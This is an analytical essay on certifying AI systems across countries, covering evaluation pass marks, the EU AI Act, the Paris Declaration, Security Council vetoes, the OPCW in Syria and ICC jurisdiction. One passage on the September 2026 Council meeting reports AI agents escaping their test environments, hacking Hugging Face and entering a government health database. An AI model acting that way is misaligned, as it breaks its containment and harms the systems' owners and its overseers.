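*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who all work at Google, grouped the questions into families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

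The exam itself has no official pass mark. With three invented ones, the five models would do as follows:

| Pass mark | Rule 1: single tries | Rule 2: consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | All five pass | All five pass |
| 90% | All five pass | At least one passes and at least one fails |
| 95% | All five pass | None passes |

If A's law sets a pass mark of 95% on single tries and B's sets 95% for consistency, A will certify all five models and B will certify none, even though both require 95% on the same exam. If B has also agreed to recognise A's certificates, it must let in five models that fail its own legal standard.

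Two countries that disagree about what makes a model reliable can still certify the same models if their pass marks differ. If B lowered its mark to 80%, it would certify the same five models as A. But the two might reach different results on the next model, for instance if it scored 97% on single tries and 78% for consistency.

The gap between the two rules would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, and the river AI might avoid most of those because it reads gauges as numbers.

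The better rule depends on how people will use the AI. A system that is right 97% of the time could be very useful if an engineer checks the dam schedule every morning. If nobody checks it and errors on different days are independent, the chance of a 30-day month without a mistake is 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or about 40%, so B's farmers would be right to want the stricter rule.

If A shared its full record of every question, try and grade, B could apply its own rule to the results, and the two would not have to agree on one. But once questions are public, developers can train models on them, and the test stops measuring much. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions. A would probably have to show B its unreleased questions in confidence, which requires more trust than posting a score online.

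### Article 39 of the EU's AI Act

EU law already has a way to authorise foreign testers. The AI Act requires some high-risk AI systems to pass an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Under Article 39, an assessment body in a non-EU country may do the same work if the EU has an agreement with that country. The foreign body must either meet the requirements for European ones, such as competent staff and independence from the developer, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

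A Canadian body authorised under Article 39 would test systems against the EU's rules, so the EU would have to trust Canadian testers but not accept Canadian standards. This is narrower than accepting another country's certificates, and it avoids the problem of two pass marks because only the EU's would apply.

Under the Act's preamble, the European Commission should seek such agreements, but as of early December 2026 the EU does not appear to have concluded any for AI. Its older agreements with Australia, Japan, the United States and other countries cover particular kinds of product, such as telecommunications equipment.

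An agreement would also leave out many of the systems that matter here. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including frontier models, and notified bodies do not certify them. The Act lets developers assess many high-risk systems themselves, including safety components in water and electricity supply. If the river ran through the EU and its AI fell into this group, a Canadian body would have no independent assessment to take over.

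### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 deals more directly with frontier models. Its signatories promised a common evaluation framework with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They singled out the network as a group that could make evaluation results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

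The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent testers, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company could therefore refuse a tester and say it had kept its promise.

According to the list that Government.nl published the next day, the signatories were:

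- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only four of the network's ten members signed, and Singapore, which did more of the joint testing than anyone else, was not among them.

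The published versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations, and says others may still sign. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word. This may only reflect a late edit, but a country would need verification before relying on someone else's test.

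CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The complaint is fair, because the text sets no pass mark or deadline for the common framework and does not oblige a government to act on another's findings. Publishing results in one format would still be useful, because regulators could see where their testers disagree.

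Interest in comparable testing extends beyond the signatories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, called for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Two of the civil society groups on Canada's list, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, contributed to the report. Most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation and verification, which means many governments could not yet contribute much to a shared system.

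### From comparable results to accepted certificates

Suppose Canada and Japan, which both belong to the network and signed the declaration, wanted to accept each other's certificates for AI systems. They would have to do roughly the following:

1. Test the same system, with the same version, settings and instructions, and decide which updates require a new test.
2. Find out how often their testers disagree. Each could grade a sample of the other's answers without seeing the other's grades, after agreeing how much disagreement was tolerable.
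3. Choose a rule for passing that suits a particular use, or share enough of the results for each to apply its own.
4. Check that the other country's testers are competent, independent of the developer, and able to get the access they need.
5. Promise to accept the certificates, and settle when either country may refuse one.

The network has made some progress on the first two steps. Its exercises have also given members some idea of one another's abilities, although nobody has inspected the institutes the way ICAO inspects aviation regulators.

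The third step is only partly technical. Engineers can estimate how many bad dam schedules a system will issue in a year, but they have no special right to decide how many the people downstream should accept. The fifth step requires a legal commitment that the institutes cannot make for their governments. Canada's and Japan's institutes could start grading each other's answers next month without asking either parliament. But a promise to let a foreign certificate replace a domestic test would need at least ministers' approval, and probably legislation. That promise would be hardest to get for the systems that make the most important decisions.

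## Great-power vetoes: from the Baruch Plan to the United Nations talks of 2026

C can ignore the river treaty because it never joined. But C almost certainly belongs to the United Nations, and under Article 25 of the UN Charter all 193 members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In principle, the Council could order C to run its dam on the AI's schedule, and C could not object that it had never consented. The Council would first have to find that the dispute threatened international peace, then pass the order under its own voting rule, which has blocked many less ambitious orders.

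### Nine votes and no permanent member against

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any decision except a procedural one needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. One permanent member can therefore block a resolution that the other fourteen members support. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but is willing to let it pass can abstain, which by long practice does not count as a veto.

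A permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or a friend from penalties. The rest of the UN cannot take the veto away, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet to debate each veto. The debate may embarrass the country that cast the veto, but the Assembly cannot overturn it.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it tried to keep the veto out of nuclear control. The General Assembly had just created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of Canada and the eleven members of the Security Council. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines,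 and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had.

Most of this came from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had overseen that spring. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The veto would remain for the Council's other business. Acheson thought the demand added nothing and would probably prevent Soviet agreement. If a great power seized the plants and began making bombs, other governments would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would do little to settle that question.

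Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. He refused any change to the veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union also offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but the Council would still have decided on any penalties.

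Each government had reasons for the order of steps it wanted. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The veto mattered so much to the Soviet Union because most UN members were then friendly to the United States, so a body without vetoes would usually have voted with the United States.

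At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission answered to the Security Council. In June 1948 nine of the Council's eleven members voted to endorse the commission's work, and the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution, in effect blocking a limit on its own veto. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

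Dropping the clause on penalties might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin was already building a bomb and disliked foreign inspectors. When governments founded the IAEA a decade later, they gave no member of its Board a veto but left punishment mostly to the Security Council, so the Board could find Iran in non-compliance but do little more.

### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. From 2014, a mission from the Convention's treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), investigated reports of new attacks, but it had authority only to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, not to name who.

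In August 2015 the Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over the next two years the investigators attributed four attacks to Syrian government forces and two to Islamic State. The four included the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed at least 80 people.

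Russia could not change these findings, but it could block both the penalties and the investigation. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the first findings. On 24 October, two days before the investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of their mandate. It vetoed another extension on 16 November. The next day it vetoed an extension of only thirty days, which twelve members had supported, and the mandate ended.

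Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples and witnesses that others had supplied. This was a weakness, although the UN had considered the town too dangerous to visit. It was a good reason to ask for better methods, and Russia did propose changes, but ending the mandate meant that nobody would investigate the next attack.

Other governments then took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. The Convention asks members to seek consensus on matters of substance and, if that fails, to decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. On 27 June 2018, at a special session that Britain had pushed for, members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Abstentions did not count, so 71 of the 106 votes cast would have been enough.

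Russia objected that this amounted to rewriting the Convention without following its amendment procedure. Under that procedure, a single vote against can defeat an amendment at the conference that considers it. The majority replied that the Convention already required its members to uphold the ban and deal with violations, and that this included naming the violator. Syria had consented to the Convention, including the two-thirds rule, so it had little ground to complain about losing a vote. It had a fairer complaint if the decision went beyond what the treaty allowed, but no court has ruled on whether it did.

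The new team attributed five attacks to Syrian government forces in its first three reports, including the chlorine attack on Douma that killed 43 people in April 2018. In a fourth report, it blamed Islamic State for another attack. Each finding rested on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Governments that wanted to impose their own sanctions could now cite an official finding, and Russia could not block further findings.

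Syria refused to let the team in, so the team worked from interviews, videos, satellite pictures and samples that others had collected. It could not arrest anyone. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, which was about the heaviest penalty they could impose themselves. Anything stronger would have had to go back to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024.

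An AI body could avoid a Council veto in the same way if its founding treaty gave it the power to test and publish. It would be wise to state that power clearly while every member is still agreeing to the text, so that nobody can later claim that the body's first unwelcome finding amends the treaty.

### One vote under four rules

Suppose fifteen states with large dams set up a body to certify AI systems, and the river AI applies. Five of the states (P, Q, R, S and T) are large, and the other ten are small. Twelve states vote to certify the AI. Q and two small states vote against because they think it takes too many risks with floods.

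Under weighted voting, members share 100 votes roughly in proportion to the electricity their dams produce. P has 35, Q 20, R 10, S 8 and T 7, and each small state has 2. A decision needs 70 votes.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Result | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 15 members | Fails | Any member |
| Five-power veto | 9 members, with none of the five large states against | Fails because of Q | Any large state, or seven members that withhold their votes |
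| Two-thirds | 10 of 15 members, if all vote | Passes, 12 to 3 | Any six members |
| Weighted votes | 70 of 100 votes | Passes, 76 to 24 | P alone, or any group with more than 30 votes |

The certificate passes under both of the last two rules, but they distribute power very differently. Under the two-thirds rule, the ten small states could certify an AI that all five large ones opposed. Weighted voting gives the five large states 80 votes, enough to certify an AI over the objections of all ten small states. Under weighted voting, P could also block a certificate that the other fourteen wanted, even without a formal veto. The International Monetary Fund works in much the same way, since its biggest decisions need 85% of the votes and the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them.

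The choice of voting weights can give one country control of an international body. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If an AI body allocated votes in those proportions and required a two-thirds majority, the United States could pass any measure alone and block any measure it opposed, even if every other country supported it.

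A veto's effect also depends on what happens when a vote fails. The Syrian investigators' mandate had an end date, so Russia only had to block its renewal. If the mandate had been permanent, Russia would have needed a new resolution to end it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was deliberately designed so that no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and they returned in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections.

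If the river AI's certificate lasts until the members withdraw it, Q can use a veto to protect the AI after a flood. If the certificate expires every year, Q cannot renew it alone, but any large state can end it over an unrelated dispute, as the American president threatened to do with Canadian aircraft. It might be best to suspend the certificate automatically for a few weeks after a serious accident, then let the members decide by a two-thirds vote whether to restore it.

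### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a briefing on frontier AI. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

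These incidents helped France argue that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Liberia's ambassador agreed that any technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

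The invited speakers asked for several things that a certifier would need. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system that would let states verify one another's commitments. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Vetoes would be less of a problem under this approach because it would avoid the subjects on which states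 would use them.

No speaker proposed giving an AI authority over people in several countries. Altman said that people must remain at the centre of decisions. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quoted him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and needed democratic processes and accountable governments. He was talking about decisions on AI, but it would be odd to demand democratic control over those decisions and not over a company's AI system that rations water across a border.

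### What Washington and Beijing want

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council in 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump made a similar point to the General Assembly the day before the 2026 meeting, though he was speaking about the UN in general. IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no global government".

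In June Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* explained that the administration did not want to give international organisations authority over standards that Russia and China could help shape. That objection is close to the Soviet one of 1946, since a country that expects to be outvoted has little reason to accept an international body's authority.

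The United States might therefore tolerate a body that compares test results, as its own institute has done with other countries' institutes, but it would almost certainly reject one whose certificate required anyone to obey an AI.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have more say. He warned against "digital hegemony", opposed exclusive technological blocs, and said every country had the right to choose its own AI products and services, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese-language report of his speech. He wanted humans always to keep the final decision in military uses of AI.

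Fu returned to the Council on 24 November for a debate on conflict and new technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) quoted him as opposing the use of technological advantage "to violate the sovereignty of other states or interfere in their internal affairs". An international certificate that C had never accepted could easily fit that description.

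China also gives up fairly little by supporting the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and most resolutions in the General Assembly, where it has no veto, are only recommendations. It has not offered to let a majority of other countries overrule it. The support may still be sincere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), an expert report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, had already argued that national rules struggle to contain risks that cross borders, and proposed a framework centred on the UN.

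China has meanwhile set up its own treaty organisation for AI in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and African and Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Analysts described the organisation as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reported that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the treaty on 31 July.

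If the organisation ever issued certificates, they would not bind the United States, just as certificates from an American-led body would not bind China. A country that wanted to sell AI to both groups might need two certificates, and countries that share a river but belong to different groups would have the same problem they have now.

### Singapore, Finland and Norway, and Barbados

The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, compared with five four years earlier. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked countries to explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He added that the world might need a body to set common technical standards for AI, and gave as examples the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications networks.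 Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, but wanted rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems could do, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

A framework convention starts with principles that nearly every country can accept, and countries add stricter duties later in separate agreements. The model is the 1992 climate convention, which almost every state joined, including the United States. But the first agreement with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, bound only the countries that ratified it, and the United States never did.

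The climate convention also shows how a veto can arise without any rule creating one. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule for most decisions, so they act by consensus. This gives a determined country a great deal of power to delay decisions, though it cannot always block them. At Cancún in 2010, the chair declared a package of decisions adopted while Bolivia was still objecting, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity. A chair would be very unlikely to overrule the United States or China in this way.

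Singapore also joined the call for control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway had led that week. Garekar described the call as a demand for binding government oversight instead of self-regulation by companies. Neither the United States nor China joined, so the call mainly shows how many smaller governments want such oversight.

The next attempt came on 23 November in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit held by Barbados and the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, minimum transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted member states to develop it within a year.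 That is very fast for a treaty, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small countries to have something like a veto of their own. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, and said the right to say "No more" had to be a condition of the sale. President Macron of France argued in a video message that market access should also depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, the French government's title for the Paris Declaration.

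Mottley's switch needs no international vote, and it would work well for an AI that runs inside Barbados. A government could stop a bad system without proving to a foreign certifier that it was bad. But the switch would not stop an agent that hacked a Barbadian bank from computers abroad. In the river case, C could switch off any AI at its own dam, but the water from B's dam would still arrive.

### What the United States and China agreed

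The Chinese and U.S. governments made some progress with each other even while rejecting parts of each other's global plans. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling incidents that involve AI and a dialogue on AI to follow in November. The channel would let one government warn or question the other if, for example, an AI agent from one country got into the other's power grid. It does not certify anything, but a certifier would need the same kind of information to know when to reconsider a certificate.

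Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported several versions of his statement. One covered "any military decisions" that an AI makes, and another meant only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second would let AI systems make many smaller decisions on their own. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds.

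Still, the two leaders had agreed about authority, which is rarer than agreeing about testing. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, they ruled out giving AI systems one kind of authority, however well the systems performed. China's position in the Council was similar, as was Balakrishnan's when he asked whether anyone wanted an AI in charge of the nuclear button. Both leaders' governments would probably veto a body that proposed to certify an AI for major military decisions, but they might allow one limited to dams or shipping.

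### Blocking a certificate from outside

A country does not need a seat to stop a certificate. If it hosts the leading developers, it can stay out of the treaty and keep the certifier away from the models. Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's scientific panel, said that the brakes on AI were in the hands of a few companies and "the few governments that host them", as quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

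An AI system's weights, its training records and the staff who could answer a certifier's questions may all be in one country. If that country has not joined, the treaty does not oblige it to help. It could also forbid the company to share the material, by imposing export controls or classifying it as secret. Even a willing company would then have to break its own country's law to be certified.

The United States already has much of what a certifier would need, though it relies largely on agreements with companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before its release, as Tanner and colleagues described. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The government's AI testing centre also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. American officials may therefore see a model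 weeks before anybody else, and they have no duty to tell a foreign body what they found.

Governments can withhold the technology as well as the information. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. In July Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, criticised what he called an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models, which he thought would badly damage the country's hopes of exporting AI. A country that has built its water system around a foreign model has reason to worry about such measures, because the host could cut off access even if the model's certificate remained valid.

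The UN panel estimates that if the United States stayed out of an AI body, the members together would host at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If China stayed out too, they would host a tenth. The members could outvote each other, but most frontier models would remain in countries not bound by their decisions.

The body could still do some testing without the host government's cooperation. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it, so the government can withhold little besides the training records. The national institutes tested several such models in their joint exercises. For a closed model, the body could buy access like any other customer and test the answers. It would see less than an inspector with full access, and the company could close the account or change the model without notice. The OPCW worked under similar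 limits when it investigated Syria from outside the country. It could still reach findings about past attacks, but a certifier has to judge what a system will do in the future.

Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, also told Stokel-Walker that a larger role for the UN would depend on convincing the American government and its allies. He called this "an extremely uphill task". Changing the voting rules of a body that the United States has not joined would not make that task easier.

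### The case for letting powerful states say no

This is also the main argument for a veto. At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, many smaller countries attacked the rule. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy. Without the veto, the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries most able to break the peace, would probably have stayed out of the UN.

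No permanent member has ever left the UN, and the veto is presumably one reason, because it lets a government block a decision even when it is outvoted. But a veto alone does not ensure that countries join or stay. The League of Nations, which preceded the UN, normally required unanimity, so nearly every member could block a decision, yet the United States never joined, and Japan and Germany left in the 1930s.

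This could help an AI body a lot. If P hosts the developers and can veto certificates, it may join, share its test results and let inspectors in, knowing that the other members cannot use what they learn to force an AI on it. Without a veto, it may not join, and the members will only be able to test P's models through a customer account.

A veto can also prevent certificates that nobody can enforce. Suppose fourteen countries certify an AI to direct ships through a strait, but a fifteenth, whose navy patrols the strait, objects. A captain might then receive one order from the AI and the opposite order from a warship. The certificate would make the strait more dangerous, even if the AI directed ships very well. A veto would at least have revealed the problem before any ships sailed.

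The reasons for letting great powers veto enforcement hardly applied in the case of Syria. In late 2017, Russia's vetoes stopped investigators from identifying who had gassed people there. Their work needed no Russian troops and gave Russia no orders.

A treaty could therefore allow a veto on only some steps. The body's staff would publish test results without a vote, and two-thirds of the members could certify that an AI system was fit. Nobody would have to obey the system until their own government agreed. P could then refuse to let the system run its dams, but it could not hide a failed flood test or stop A and B from using a system that had passed.

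This arrangement works poorly for jobs that need everyone to take part. A and B can each decide separately whether to admit a medical chatbot. But if A refuses the river AI, the AI must schedule B's dam without controlling the water that reaches it. A's refusal then also limits how well the AI can serve B, and no voting rule can remove this kind of veto.

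## Reaching people whose state never joined: the International Criminal Court

A country can usually avoid a treaty body's authority by not joining. This works less well with the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Few treaty bodies, if any, claim as much power over people whose governments never joined. The United States, China, India, Russia and Israel are not among the court's 125 member states, but it has issued arrest warrants for the leaders of Russia and Israel.

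### Territory or nationality

The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, took effect in 2002. Under Article 12, the court can normally try a member state's nationals, or anyone if the crime took place on a member's territory. If A had joined the court and C had not, a soldier from C could go on trial in The Hague for shooting prisoners in A, but normally not for shooting them in C. JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, gave the example of American forces in Afghanistan, which is a member.

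The court takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. So if C investigated its soldier honestly, the court would not take his case.

Governments argued until the end of the 1998 conference over Article 12, which sets out when the court has jurisdiction. *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction*, by Hans-Peter Kaul, who negotiated for Germany and later became a judge at the court, describes the rival proposals. Germany wanted the court to be able to try the crimes in the treaty wherever they happened. South Korea proposed that the court could act if any one of four states had joined: the state where the crime happened, the accused's state, the victim's state or the state holding the suspect. The United States wanted to require the consent of the accused's own state. The compromise kept only the first two of South Korea's four options, and 120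 states voted for the treaty. Seven voted against it, including the United States, China and Israel.

The American proposal would have left a gap. Madeline Morris, a critic of the court's reach, conceded in *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (2001) that a government that sponsors genocide is unlikely to agree to the prosecution of the people who carried it out.

Members did exempt nationals of outside states from prosecution for aggression, which roughly means planning or launching an illegal war, unless the Security Council refers the case. The court can therefore try Russia's president for war crimes in Ukraine but not for the invasion itself. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a separate tribunal to try the crime of aggression against Ukraine. A treaty on AI could likewise cover outsiders for some purposes and not for others.

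### Sudan and the Security Council

The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, which can then act regardless of where the crimes took place or the nationality of the accused. In March 2005 the Council voted eleven to none, with the United States, China, Algeria and Brazil abstaining, to refer the atrocities in Sudan's Darfur region. Sudan had signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it. The Council ordered Sudan to cooperate fully.

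Sudan had consented to this only by joining the UN. The resolution urged other states outside the Court to cooperate but did not oblige them to. It also gave those states the exclusive right to try their own citizens for crimes committed while serving in UN or African Union operations in Sudan. The United States had insisted on this exemption in return for not using its veto.

The court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. He stayed in power until the army overthrew him in 2019, and he visited several member states, including South Africa and Jordan, none of which arrested him. Sudan's new rulers imprisoned him but did not hand him over to the court. The court's first conviction over Darfur came in October 2025, against a militia leader who had surrendered five years earlier.

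Permanent members can also veto a referral, as Russia and China did for Syria in 2014.

### Can members hand over their power to try foreigners?

The case of the soldier from C is harder to explain than Bashir's, because it does not rest on a Security Council order. The court's defenders say that the rule against binding outside states does not apply, since the defendant is the soldier rather than C. But this does not explain where the court gets its power over him.

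The usual answer is that A delegated it. *The Delegation Theory and the International Criminal Court’s Jurisdiction*, a student essay, describes this as the mainstream view, and the court's prosecutors have relied on it, according to 9BR Chambers (2019). The international lawyer Dapo Akande published a well-known defence of it in 2003. The argument has four steps, and they are not equally secure:

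1. *A state may try foreigners for crimes on its territory.* Hardly anyone disputes this. If a French tourist kills someone in Nairobi, Kenya does not need France's permission to try him.
2. *It may let another court do so instead.* Akande pointed to treaties under which one state asks another to prosecute on its behalf. Critics answer that such treaties are poor evidence for doing this over the objections of the accused's state.
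3. *The other court may be an international one.* Morris and the US government reject this unless the accused's state consents.
4. *The accused may be someone who acted for a government.* This is the most contested step when the accused is a serving president or prime minister.

Morris's objection goes beyond legal form, because a court that judges a soldier for carrying out his government's policy is also judging the policy. Governments have traditionally kept some choice over how to settle disputes about their official acts, and Morris saw a conflict between that choice and the need to punish atrocities. If A tried the soldier, C could offer A compensation or propose a prisoner exchange, but it could not make the same offer to judges in The Hague. Their verdict would also carry more weight than A's, so A would be giving the court more power than A itself had.

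This describes well what C loses, but it is less clear that C had a right to it, since A could always have refused to bargain. The soldier may also get a fairer trial from judges of many nationalities than from the country whose prisoners he shot.

The United States has taken the opposite side in a similar dispute. In 1989 an American court convicted Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, over the hijacking of a Jordanian airliner in Beirut, partly under a treaty against hostage-taking that Lebanon had not joined. *The ICC's Jurisdiction Over the Nationals of Non-Party States* (Scharf, 2001), a critique of the American position, also relied on the principle that any state may prosecute certain very serious crimes. The Yunis case is an imperfect precedent because he was not a government official and he was tried in a national court.

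A state cannot delegate a power it does not have. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled that a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. A serving president must have at least as much immunity. The ICC's appeal judges held in 2019 that this immunity does not apply before an international court, but many lawyers doubt that A could delegate a prosecution it could not bring in its own courts. Sadat (2024) sets out a rival theory under which the ICC's jurisdiction is conferred rather than delegated. This theory may avoid the problem, but it is unlikely to reassure a government that already thinks the court has too much power.

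### The warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

In March 2023 the court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Ukraine had not yet joined the court, but had accepted its jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory after Russia first attacked in 2014. Russia rejected the warrant and opened criminal cases against the court's prosecutor and several judges. President Biden called the warrant justified, although Russia, like the United States, had not joined the court.

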